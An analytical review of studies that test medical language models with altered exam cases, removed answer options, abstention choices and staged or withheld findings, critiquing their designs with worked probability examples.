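The problem is larger when a model rewrites a whole case. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one emphasising money and work and the other family and tradition. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical version and about 54% on the two patient versions. In one case about a patient with dementia, the rewriting model changed "no hallucinations" to "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the twelve models then chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for hallucinations.

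Three physicians checked 100 of these cases and found no missing or altered facts. But other models used as judges flagged at least one added clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, in 79% to 94% of the patient-voice retellings. The accuracy gap was no larger in cases with more additions, which suggests that the additions aren't its main cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the retellings changed more than the voice.

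*The MedPerturb Dataset* by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) is one of the few direct comparisons of how the same changes affect models and people. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med answered questions about 800 original and altered cases, and so did 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. The researchers conclude that gender and style changes affected the models more, while replacing a case with an AI-written conversation or summary affected the students more.

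The first half of that conclusion is doubtful because the study measured stability with mutual information, which expresses how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that answers "no" to every case is perfectly stable, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so they would have scored low on that question however stable they were. The second half is also open to doubt because no student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changed answers may reflect differences between students.

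Distractions can affect experienced doctors too. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study of 25 physicians who watched recorded consultations. They were more likely to miss key data when the recording contained two complications, such as limited English and emotional volatility.

### True cues that suggest a less likely diagnosis

The hardest statements to classify are facts about the patient that suggest a less likely disease. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar (2026) wrote 100 cases, each with and without one such fact, or "cue", such as a trip, a job or a relative's illness. Both versions have the same four answer options, including the "lure", which is the disease the cue suggests. The model must choose the single most probable diagnosis.

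The researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning switched off. They also gave 21 of the cases to 47 participants, most of them doctors and eight medical students. The table shows the results on those 21 cases.

| | Chose the lure, no cue | Chose the lure, cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
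| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The cue misled people as well, but every model chose the wrong answer it suggested more often than they did. Similar cues also misled people in earlier studies with a similar design. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, medical students diagnosed 27% of cases correctly without a striking but misleading finding, 11% when it came at the beginning and 17% when it came at the end. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes the same effect in residents.

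The answer key determines whether choosing the lure is a mistake, and Nadkarni and Omar's example is debatable. A 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days. The answer in the key is a respiratory infection. The cue is that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, and the lure is malaria.

In an invented example, 100,000 young men in a country without malaria have these symptoms. Ten of them have malaria, all caught abroad, and 100 of the others have also just returned from a country where malaria is common. Without the travel history, the probability of malaria is 0.01%. With it, the probability is 10 in 110, or 9%. A respiratory infection is still far more likely, so the answer key is correct. But the trip has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and a 9% chance of a disease that can kill within days warrants a blood test that same day. The travel history is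 therefore irrelevant to "What is the most probable diagnosis?" but decisive for "What should the doctor do next?" If malaria were somewhat more common among such travellers, the travel history would change the answer to the first question too.

Nadkarni and Omar had physicians on their team remove cases in which the cue made the lure the most probable answer. They also point out that the outside participants agreed with the key 86.3% of the time, but that figure is for the versions without the cue. With the cue, agreement was 54.6%, and in a third of the responses that chose the lure, the participant said it was the most probable diagnosis. The keys for the 79 cases that the participants didn't see have less support. Without a cue, the three strongest models agreed with the key 99.1% of the time on the 21 cases that the participants saw, but only 65.2% of the time across all 100.

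The models' answers also depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt emphasised common causes and warned against vivid details, the three strongest models chose the lure in 25.6% of the cases with a cue, down from 50.7%. When it emphasised not missing serious diseases, they chose it in 73.5% of these cases. Some of the apparent error therefore reflects how cautious the models' answers were, which a prompt can change.

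### Checking that a statement is irrelevant

The most serious design error is to call a statement irrelevant when it isn't. Suppose the writer replaces the neighbour's dog with "His sister was diagnosed with tuberculosis last month." This also describes someone else's illness, so it looks like a bystander sentence. But tuberculosis spreads through the air and can cause a shadow on an X-ray. The doctor should ask about contact, test the patient's sputum and perhaps isolate him. An evaluation that treats the sister's illness as noise may mark a model wrong for correctly ordering the sputum test.

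Simple rules don't prevent this. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a prompt for generating such sentences, with the rule that they must not directly involve the patient. The sister's tuberculosis satisfies that rule. One of the prompt's sample sentences is about the aunt's friend's parrot, which has been unusually quiet. This is harmless in most cases, but sick parrots can transmit a form of pneumonia, so a doctor might ask whether the 68-year-old had been near the bird. Whether a statement is irrelevant depends on the case and the question, so someone has to check each combination.

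Hong and colleagues had two PhD students in epidemiology review 100 of the altered questions. For each one, the students judged whether the added sentence changed the correct option and whether a clinician would use it as evidence. Neither answered yes to either question, but on the second, one answered "possibly" for one case and the other for four. The second question is useful because a fact can matter without changing the most likely diagnosis, as in the malaria case. Asking whether the sentence would change the next test or treatment would identify cases like the tuberculosis example.

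The reviewers should also not know the intended answer. Cai and colleagues had one specialist review the remarks in 51 cases. The specialist judged every remark irrelevant, but could see the correct diagnosis. Once a reviewer knows the diagnosis, anything unrelated to it looks unimportant. A better check is to give some clinicians the original case and others the altered one, and see whether their answers differ.

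If a reviewer finds no faults in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 6% for 51 cases. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell by only 1.5 points, so a few faulty statements that the reviewer never saw could in principle explain the whole drop. The same faults could not explain a drop of 9 points, so the writer has to check the items more carefully when testing a better model.

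### What a drop in accuracy shows

The model may be following surface cues by matching a word in the added sentence to one of the options. If so, its new errors should favour that option. Hong and colleagues found that their models chose it 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without the added sentence. They also tested equally irrelevant sentences that pointed to the correct option. Average accuracy across four models was about 65% with no added sentence, 41% when the sentence pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. This is strong evidence that the models rely on surface cues, because sentences that merely confused them would have lowered accuracy in both cases.

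Irrelevant information does more harm when a model's knowledge is weak. Hong and colleagues found that, on questions two of the models had originally answered correctly, the added sentence switched the model to the suggested option 57% to 78% of the time when it had only barely preferred the right answer, but 10% to 25% of the time when its preference was strong. Some of the original correct answers were therefore close to guesses, which may partly explain why stronger models lose less accuracy.

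A drop can also occur when a model reasonably uses a cue that the author thought was useless, as with the trip to Nigeria. The model's explanation may help identify such cases. In the Amazon study, Llama 3.1 8B attributed a man's kidney failure to scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, because he had installed granite countertops and granite contains silica. Silica dust is a risk factor for scleroderma in people who cut stone, so the countertops would have been relevant if he were a stonemason. He had only renovated his kitchen, however, and a recent heart procedure explained his symptoms much better, so the model was at fault. But explanations aren't always reliable. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the model called a remark about a parrot a red herring and then used it as a clue.

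Some answers change by chance, so the tester should run the original version several times to see how much the score varies, and use a paired significance test to compare the two versions. Counting changes in each direction also helps, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains nine has changed on nineteen cases, while its score has dropped by only one.

Adding any text may change a model's response. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed cases to nine models one finding at a time, and the models could either wait or give a diagnosis. They then inserted either a repeat of an earlier finding or some irrelevant text. Neither adds information, but the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. To isolate the effect of mentioning the neighbour's dog, a tester could therefore run a third version of the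 vignette that repeats the patient's cough in the same place, and compare the two altered versions.

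## Adding wrong options and removing the right one

A test writer can also change the answer options without changing the patient's story. For the 68-year-old with the shadow on the X-ray, the options so far have been pneumonia and heart failure. The writer could make the choice harder by adding lung cancer and a blood clot in the lung, or could replace "pneumonia" with "None of the above". Neither change affects the evidence about the patient, so a doctor who thought pneumonia most likely should still think so, and should choose "None of the above" when pneumonia isn't listed.

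Guo and colleagues made both changes to questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult real cases from the *JAMA* journals. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams and mostly tests recall. Each *JAMA* case comes with the question "What would you do next?" and four options. Fifteen open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered 400. Across all versions of the questions, the 17 models gave more than 2.6 million answers.

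### More wrong options

Each question kept its right answer and one to three of its own wrong options, chosen at random (up to four on MedQA). Accuracy fell with each added wrong option. On the JAMA cases, the 17 models averaged 71.1% with one wrong option, 59.3% with two and 52.5% with three. GPT-5.2 fell from 90.0% to 83.8% and then 78.5%.

Some of this is lost luck. A blind guess is right half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, then

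share known = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On this rough assumption, the average model knew 42% of the answers with one wrong option and 37% with three, so most of its 19-point drop in accuracy comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. The share GPT-5.2 knew fell from 80% to 71%, so most of its smaller drop comes from knowing fewer answers.

The same correction weakens Guo and colleagues' claim that larger models are less affected by extra options. On MedQA, adding a second wrong option lowered the smallest Qwen 2.5 model's score by 14 points and the largest model's by only 7. But more of the smallest model's correct answers were lucky guesses, which an extra option makes less likely. After correction for guessing, both scores fell by about 5 points.

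Once a question's existing wrong options are used up, any new ones must be plausible but incorrect. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) avoided writing new options by pooling those of several related questions into one list. Every model did worse on the pooled lists. On a medical set with images, the best of nine models fell from 42.9% to 34.9%. To test whether length alone caused the drop, they filled equally long lists with answers to unrelated questions. With these lists, every text model scored at least as well on reading-comprehension questions as it had with the original options.

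### Taking the right answer away

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), published in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was now the only correct choice, and 68 questions passed, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. They tested six models, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed all six to reason step by step, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*

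Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that, of the 68 questions, DeepSeek got six wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These may be drops in the number of correct answers compared with the original questions, not total errors, because Llama's 26 out of 68 is 38%, which matches the largest fall in performance that Guo and colleagues cite from this study. If so, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, ChatGPT's by 26 and Llama's by 38.

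The 32 rejected questions matter as much as the scores. The wrong options in an exam may only be less likely than the correct answer, so deleting the correct answer can leave a second-best option that a reasonable doctor would accept. The risk is greatest when the question asks what to do next, because several actions may be sensible. Guo and colleagues made the same swap automatically and describe no clinical review of the results. If a third of their altered questions also had a defensible answer left, a model could quite often choose a listed option without making a mistake.

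When the options were three wrong answers and "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in 50.7% of the JAMA cases and GPT-4o in 29.8%. The average for all 17 models was 26.0%, about what random choice would give. GPT-5.2's rate had been 83.8% with one wrong option and 63.0% with two, so it fell about three times as fast as its accuracy did. Guo and colleagues interpret such drops as evidence that models increasingly avoid abstaining as wrong options are added.

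A simpler explanation is that a longer list is more likely to include a wrong option that the model would choose. Suppose that in 49% of cases GPT-5.2 would choose exactly one of the three wrong options over "None of the above". A random draw of one wrong option would include that option a third of the time, and a draw of two would include it two-thirds of the time. The model would then choose wrongly in 16%, 33% and 49% of cases with one, two and three wrong options. The actual figures were 16%, 37% and 49%, so this effect alone accounts for nearly all of the decline.

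### The humility deficit

Guo and colleagues combine the two tests into one measure, which they call the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy with the right option present − abstention rate with it absent

On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 78.5% of the time when it was listed but rejected the list only 50.7% of the time when it wasn't, a difference of 27.8 percentage points. In 400 cases, that is about 314 right answers and about 203 rejections.

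A model can have a small deficit simply because it guesses. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on both tests, for a deficit of zero, and Llama 3.2 1B came close with 24.4% and 24.0%. The deficit rose to 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.5 for the 70B version. Part of that rise is because the smallest model had no accuracy above chance to lose. But the 70B model was also less cautious than the 8B, with an abstention rate of 31.7% compared with 42.5%.

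That pattern does not hold for GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study. Guo and colleagues write that it had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but their tables show it with the highest abstention rate on the JAMA cases and a smaller deficit than GPT-4o's 39.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B had a negative deficit on MedQA, where it rejected 78.2% of lists without the right answer but found the right answer only 62.1% of the time.

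The measure also can't detect a model that abstains too much. In this design, "None of the above" appears only when it is correct, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. The test needs questions that offer both the right answer and a way to decline.

Another weakness of the measure is that a model's deficit can shrink because its accuracy falls. When Guo and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, average abstention with three wrong options rose by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Average accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and fell by 2.0 points on the third, but GPT-5.2 lost between 10 and 13.2 points of accuracy on each set. On the JAMA cases, that loss alone would have cut GPT-5.2's deficit nearly in half, even if the model had abstained no more often.

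### "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The wording of the opt-out option strongly affected how often models chose it. GPT-5.2 chose it in about 50% of the JAMA cases when it read "None of the above", 25% when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". The average across all models followed the same order on every question set. Guo and colleagues treat the three wordings as functionally equivalent, since each avoids a wrong answer, and suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority.

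But "None of the above" and "I don't know" don't mean the same thing. When pneumonia is missing from the list, a model that is fairly sure the 68-year-old has pneumonia can truthfully choose "None of the above". If the list offers "I don't know" instead, the model has no accurate option, because "I don't know" would misreport what it believes. Its choice of heart failure is then little evidence about its humility. The two wordings would be comparable only in cases where the model is unsure.

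Guo and colleagues also offered both answers together, telling models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out the other options and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough. On average, models chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of questions and a wrong option for 52% to 71%, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. These results are better evidence of overconfidence because the instructions gave each option a clear meaning.

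The effect of adding "I don't know" alone is less clear. Only four of the 17 models shifted towards it as expected. Some of the others chose more wrong options and some chose fewer. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With step-by-step reasoning, they fell by 6 on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. Changes of 2 or 3 points in 400 questions could easily be chance, especially as Guo and colleagues used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. The larger changes go in opposite directions, so they don't support a general claim that the option does harm.

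### Following the exam format

A model trained on exam questions that always include a right answer may choose the best remaining option even when it rates that option as unlikely to be correct. The arithmetic of the invented case shows that this choice can be reasonable.

Suppose a list that includes heart failure but not pneumonia appears in 50% of the questions whose answer is heart failure, since many writers would not think to include pneumonia. Suppose it appears in only 10% of the questions whose answer is pneumonia, because right answers are rarely left out. The list then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for pneumonia, which exactly cancels the evidence from the shadow on the film. The probability of pneumonia drops from 77% to 40%, and heart failure becomes the better choice. If the instructions said that the right answer had been removed from half of all questions, the 10% would rise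 to about 50%, the ratio would be at least 1, and "None of the above" would again be the best answer.

The prompt's instructions should therefore matter a great deal, and recent results on MedQA suggest that they do. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) mixed 250 intact questions with 250 that had the right answer removed. The prompt let models abstain, but the answer list had no option for doing so. A second version of the prompt told them to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was clearly correct. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) instead included the option "None of the other answers is correct" and told models that such an option might be the right one. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option after the right one was removed.

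| Study | Way to decline | GPT model | Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues, first prompt | Allowed by the prompt, not in the list | GPT-5.4: 64% | Opus 4.7: 81% |
| Handler and colleagues, strict prompt | Required by the prompt when unsure, not in the list | GPT-5.4: 42% | Opus 4.7: 65% |
| Guo and colleagues | In the list and mentioned in the prompt | GPT-5.2: 26% | Not tested |
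| Afrasyab | In the list and mentioned in the prompt | GPT-5.5: 12% | Opus 4.8: 18% |

The models and their reasoning settings differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-5.4 and did much better with a printed option, so newer models probably don't explain the whole difference. Guo and colleagues argue that the humility deficit is an inherent bias that prompting can't easily fix, because their main trends held in preliminary tests with other instructions. The strict prompt's effect is evidence against this. It cut wrong choices from about 70% to 48% across the five models that Handler and colleagues tested. Four of the models lost only about 1 point of accuracy on intact questions, but the fifth, Grok 3, lost much more.

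On the 100 questions Afrasyab used, the four models scored 92% to 96% when the right answer was present and declined 82% to 94% of the time when it was absent, so their humility deficits were only 2 to 10 points. That is the most favourable result for current models. But the printed option was always correct when it appeared, so this test can't detect excessive caution either.

Eltahir and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by testing two formats with the same reading-comprehension questions and the same answers removed. One format used a pooled list, and its instructions allowed "none" as an answer to any question. The other gave each question its own short list with "none of these" printed as an option. Qwen3-32B answered 99% of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 52% in the second, while Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% and 10%. With the printed option, ten of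 the eleven models also declined more of the answerable questions. The pooled lists were longer, so printing the option may not account for the whole effect.

### Separating format-following from overconfidence

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested models on a benchmark called MedQAbstain. They removed the right answer and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. Without the question, the models had no medical reason to be confident, so this looks more like a habit of always answering than a misjudgment about the patient.

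Models do not always choose a medical answer when they lack the information to support one. Afrasyab removed the patient's case from MedQA questions, leaving the final question and the options, and added an option saying there was not enough information. The four models chose a medical answer only 10% to 20% of the time. On MedMCQA they did so 86% to 92% of the time, which Afrasyab attributes to the questions being short and often answerable without a case.

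Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, compared the effect of adding an abstention option with the effect of removing evidence. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, has four versions of each question: the original, one with an abstention option, one with key details removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by how many answer options a model needs to keep to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Adding the abstention option increased this number more than removing the details did, though part of the increase may come simply from having one more option on the list. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step prompts made little difference to abstention.

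Machcha and colleagues also had annotators judge whether abstaining was appropriate once the details had been removed, and they said it was in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages fit a sample of 49 cases in which the model abstained seven times, five of them appropriately. The paper concludes that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, so there is no sign that the model picked the right cases, and seven abstentions are too few to tell whether it did.

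A better test would vary only what the model is told about the answer options. Every run would use the same questions, with the right answer removed from half of them and "None of the above" included in all of them. One group of runs would get no information about missing answers, and the other would be told that half the questions are missing the right answer. If wrong choices fall sharply in the second group while accuracy on the intact questions stays about the same, the model had been choosing wrong options because the format implied that one of the listed answers was right. None of the medical studies above told models how often the answer would be missing.

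To help interpret each response, the tester can ask for a diagnosis before showing any options. This separates models that wrongly diagnosed heart failure from the start from those that correctly diagnosed pneumonia but switched to heart failure when given the shortened list. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that models do much worse without options, so the second kind will be rarer than multiple-choice scores suggest. The tester can also ask how likely the chosen option is to be correct. A model that gives heart failure a 20% chance is following the format, but one that gives it 90% is overconfident.

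Format-following can't explain every failure. Handler and colleagues also gave their models 861 health questions in open conversation, with no options to choose from, and another language model judged an average of 30% of the answers inappropriately direct. Format-following also doesn't easily explain the errors that remained when Afrasyab printed the option and pointed it out. The error rates were as high as 18% on MedQA and ranged from 25% to 41% on MedMCQA. Defensible second-best answers might explain these errors, since the clinician in Bedi's study rejected 32 of 100 questions altered in the same way. A clinical review of the questions that models got wrong would show how many of the errors are real.

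## Withholding findings and letting the model ask

A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can usually find out more rather than guess or decline to answer. Multiple-choice items don't allow for this, but a test writer can allow for it by withholding part of the case. The simplest method is to hide one kind of finding and still ask for a diagnosis. Revealing the case in stages is more realistic, and revealing only what the model requests is more realistic still.

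In the invented case, hiding the X-ray returns the probability of pneumonia to 40%. A doctor who has to answer at once should say heart failure, and will be right for 60 of every 100 patients. A doctor who has the X-ray says pneumonia if it shows a shadow and heart failure if it doesn't. Of 1,000 patients, this doctor correctly diagnoses 240 with pneumonia and 528 with heart failure, or about 77 in every 100. Because the X-ray adds about 17 correct diagnoses per 100 patients, the right response when it is hidden is to request it.

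The same arithmetic shows when to stop asking. Suppose the doctor has seen the film and considers listening for crackles. With a shadow on the film, the probability of pneumonia is 80% if there are crackles and 70% if there aren't. Without a shadow, it is 27% if there are crackles and 23% if there aren't. Listening for crackles never changes which diagnosis is more likely, so a model that skips this check loses no diagnostic accuracy.

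The value of a finding also depends on the decision the doctor faces. Under the penalties used earlier, treating for pneumonia is worthwhile above a probability of 20%. Patients without a shadow still have a 23% probability of pneumonia, so the doctor would treat everyone, whatever the film shows. An item that tests the choice of next step must therefore make the decision clear.

### Hiding one kind of finding

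In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) took 469 diagnostic cases from MedQA and two other collections and sorted the facts in each case into six categories. They then deleted one category at a time and had Llama 3.3 70B name the diagnosis without asking any questions. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging. Removing either the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by only about 7 points.

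Some of the loss in these drops is unavoidable, although Wong and colleagues present them as a weakness of current models. Even the perfect reader loses 17 points without the film, about as much as Llama lost without imaging. To measure how much of a drop is due to the model, a tester needs either doctors' answers to the same masked cases or cases with known probabilities.

How much performance drops when a category is withheld depends as much on the cases as on the model. Exam writers often put the decisive finding in a blood test, and removing a fact has little effect if it also appears elsewhere in the case. Many of the cases also had no social history to remove, so a tester should measure the drop for each category only on cases that contain it.

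### Choosing the best question

MedClarify is also the name of the system that Wong and colleagues built to recover the missing facts. It chooses questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty, which it measures as entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each p is the probability of one candidate diagnosis, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain. With two candidates, its maximum is 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

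With pneumonia at 40% and heart failure at 60%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Seeing the film would lower it to 0.78 bits on average, a gain of 0.19. Listening for crackles instead would give a gain of 0.09 bits, so the film comes first. Once the doctor has seen the film, listening for crackles would give a further gain of less than 0.01 bits.

MedClarify has no such table of probabilities, so it uses a language model's estimates instead. The model lists candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each, then writes questions meant to refute the leading candidate, support the less likely ones or explore something new. The system picks the question with the highest expected gain, asks a simulated patient (another language model that has the full record) and updates the scores. It gives less weight to uncertainty between related diseases, such as two types of pneumonia, than to uncertainty between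 unrelated ones.

In the hardest test, Wong and colleagues hid all six categories at once. This reduced one case to a 50-year-old man with severe lower chest pain for an hour. A model without this selection method asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis.

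Across all the cases in this test, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than a model that answered at once, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the model with ordinary questions, so most of the benefit came from asking anything at all. The pattern reversed when just one category was missing. On 170 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) collection, ordinary questions gained less than 2 points over answering at once when laboratory results or imaging were missing, while MedClarify gained 11.5 points without laboratory results and 23.7 without imaging. Almost any question helps when nearly everything is missing, but the model has to identify the missing result when there is only one.

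These gains may be smaller in practice. The simulated patient gives clear yes-or-no answers and reveals one fact per question, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the system's performance. A stronger model may also benefit less. With GPT-5.1, the advantage over ordinary questions on one of the collections was 2.3 points, or about three cases out of 129. Entropy also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do, so a question that rules out an unlikely but deadly disease may be the right one to ask even if it gains few bits.

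### Revealing the case in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages, with the earlier stages still visible. As they went, they answered questions about which diagnoses to consider, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and how to manage the patient, plus some miscellaneous ones. Each model worked through every case three times.

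The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis. They often fell short of a fully correct answer on more than 80% of the differential questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, when clinicians would still be uncertain.

The scoring explains part of this result. The model must select all the options that apply, and a response earns full credit only if it includes every right option and no wrong one. Suppose a question lists eight diagnoses and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will judge all eight correctly only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), for a failure rate of 83%. A final-diagnosis question presumably has a single right answer, so this rule lowers scores on it much less.

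That would also explain how the models' overall accuracy could be between 81% and 90% despite near-total failure on one of the five types of question. In the study's regression, accuracy on differential questions was about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnoses. If accuracy on differential questions were under 20%, accuracy on final diagnoses would be around 40%, and the overall average could not reach 81%. The accuracy figures therefore probably give credit for partly correct answers, while the failure rates do not.

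A failure rate also doesn't show which mistake the model made. A model would fail if it named one diagnosis and stopped, or if it listed too many. Only the first mistake is settling too early, and a tester could tell the two apart by counting missing and extra options separately.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combine the five types of question into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plot the five accuracies on the spokes of a radar chart, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a, b, c, d and e, this works out as

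score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

A model with the same accuracy on all five gets a score equal to the square of that accuracy. According to the study, the score separates models whose accuracies are close together, since it runs from 0.64 to 0.78. But squaring accuracies of 81% and 90% gives 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring alone would produce a spread at least as wide. The models also rank almost identically on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

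The score also doesn't reliably reward balance, although it was meant to. A model with 74% accuracy on every type of question gets 0.548. A model with 90% on three types and 50% on the other two has the same average, but gets 0.554 if its two weak types are next to each other on the chart and 0.522 if they aren't. The order of the types on the chart is arbitrary, so reporting the five accuracies separately is more informative.

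Rao and colleagues left the models' reasoning modes off, so the results may understate how well the same products would work for a doctor. They also tested no clinicians, so it is unclear how many doctors would select exactly the right set of diagnoses.

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 did include doctors. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on actual emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three moments, from the first assessment in the emergency room to admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Without the physicians' score to show how hard the cases were, 67% could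 look like a poor result.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

Staged cases supply the next finding whether or not the model asks for it. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can detect when they need more information. They showed models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the record for each of 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, giving 200 situations. In each, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician.

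The design is blinded, so the model isn't told how much of the record it has seen or whether anything remains. The list of available questions appears only after the model has chosen to ask, because showing it earlier would reveal that the record was incomplete, and the model could then choose to ask without judging the evidence. The model picks one question from the list, receives the answer from the patient's record, and must then diagnose or defer.

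Yang and Wu tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had seen three-quarters of the record. Qwen asked for more information 80% of the time when it had seen a quarter of the record. It still asked 50% of the time when it had seen the whole record and nothing remained to reveal, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

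Qwen's requests may not be failures. Under the blinding, the model is not told that the record is complete. DDXPlus records contain symptoms and medical history but no X-rays or blood tests, so a doctor who had read a complete record might well want a test. To call a request wrong, a tester needs an answer key for the action as well as the diagnosis, and Yang and Wu acknowledge that DDXPlus has no key for actions. The invented case does have one. If the goal is diagnosis, the model should request the film when it is missing and stop once it has been provided.

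### Does the model ask good questions?

A correct diagnosis after a question doesn't show that the question was good, since any extra fact might have helped. So each time Qwen made a request that the record could answer, Yang and Wu also ran a control in which the computer revealed a randomly chosen item from the same hidden part of the record. The table compares the results for the 105 requests.

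| | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis afterwards | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave the correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Correct, among diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own questions seem to have made it more likely to commit, though the difference is borderline. They did not clearly make it more accurate. In the 81 pairs where the item Qwen asked for differed from the random one, each led to the better outcome 16 times.

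Revealing items at random is a demanding control because every hidden item comes from the patient's own record. Even a random draw often reveals something relevant, whereas a random question on a ward would usually be useless. The sample is also too small to rule out a real benefit, since the margin of error on the 5.7-point rise in correct diagnoses ranges from a 3-point loss to a 14-point gain.

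Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. It gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it gave 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones, as calculated from the reported changes. Letting the model ask seems to have prevented many correct diagnoses but almost no wrong ones.

The protocol probably caused much of that loss. When Qwen asked for information that didn't exist, the case ended without a diagnosis. This happened in 25 situations, while the number of diagnoses fell by 29. Some of the 25 might have ended in abstention anyway. A doctor who learns that no more results are coming still has to decide what to do, so a fairer protocol would tell the model that nothing further is available and ask for its final choice.

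### Making the model request each finding

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) introduces OncoRounds, a test in which the model has to think of its own requests. It consists of 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds: the first outpatient visit, the first week on the ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round the model reads a short scenario, requests one item of information per turn, and then gives a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan. A language model scored the responses, and the researchers checked its scoring against an experienced haematologist's.

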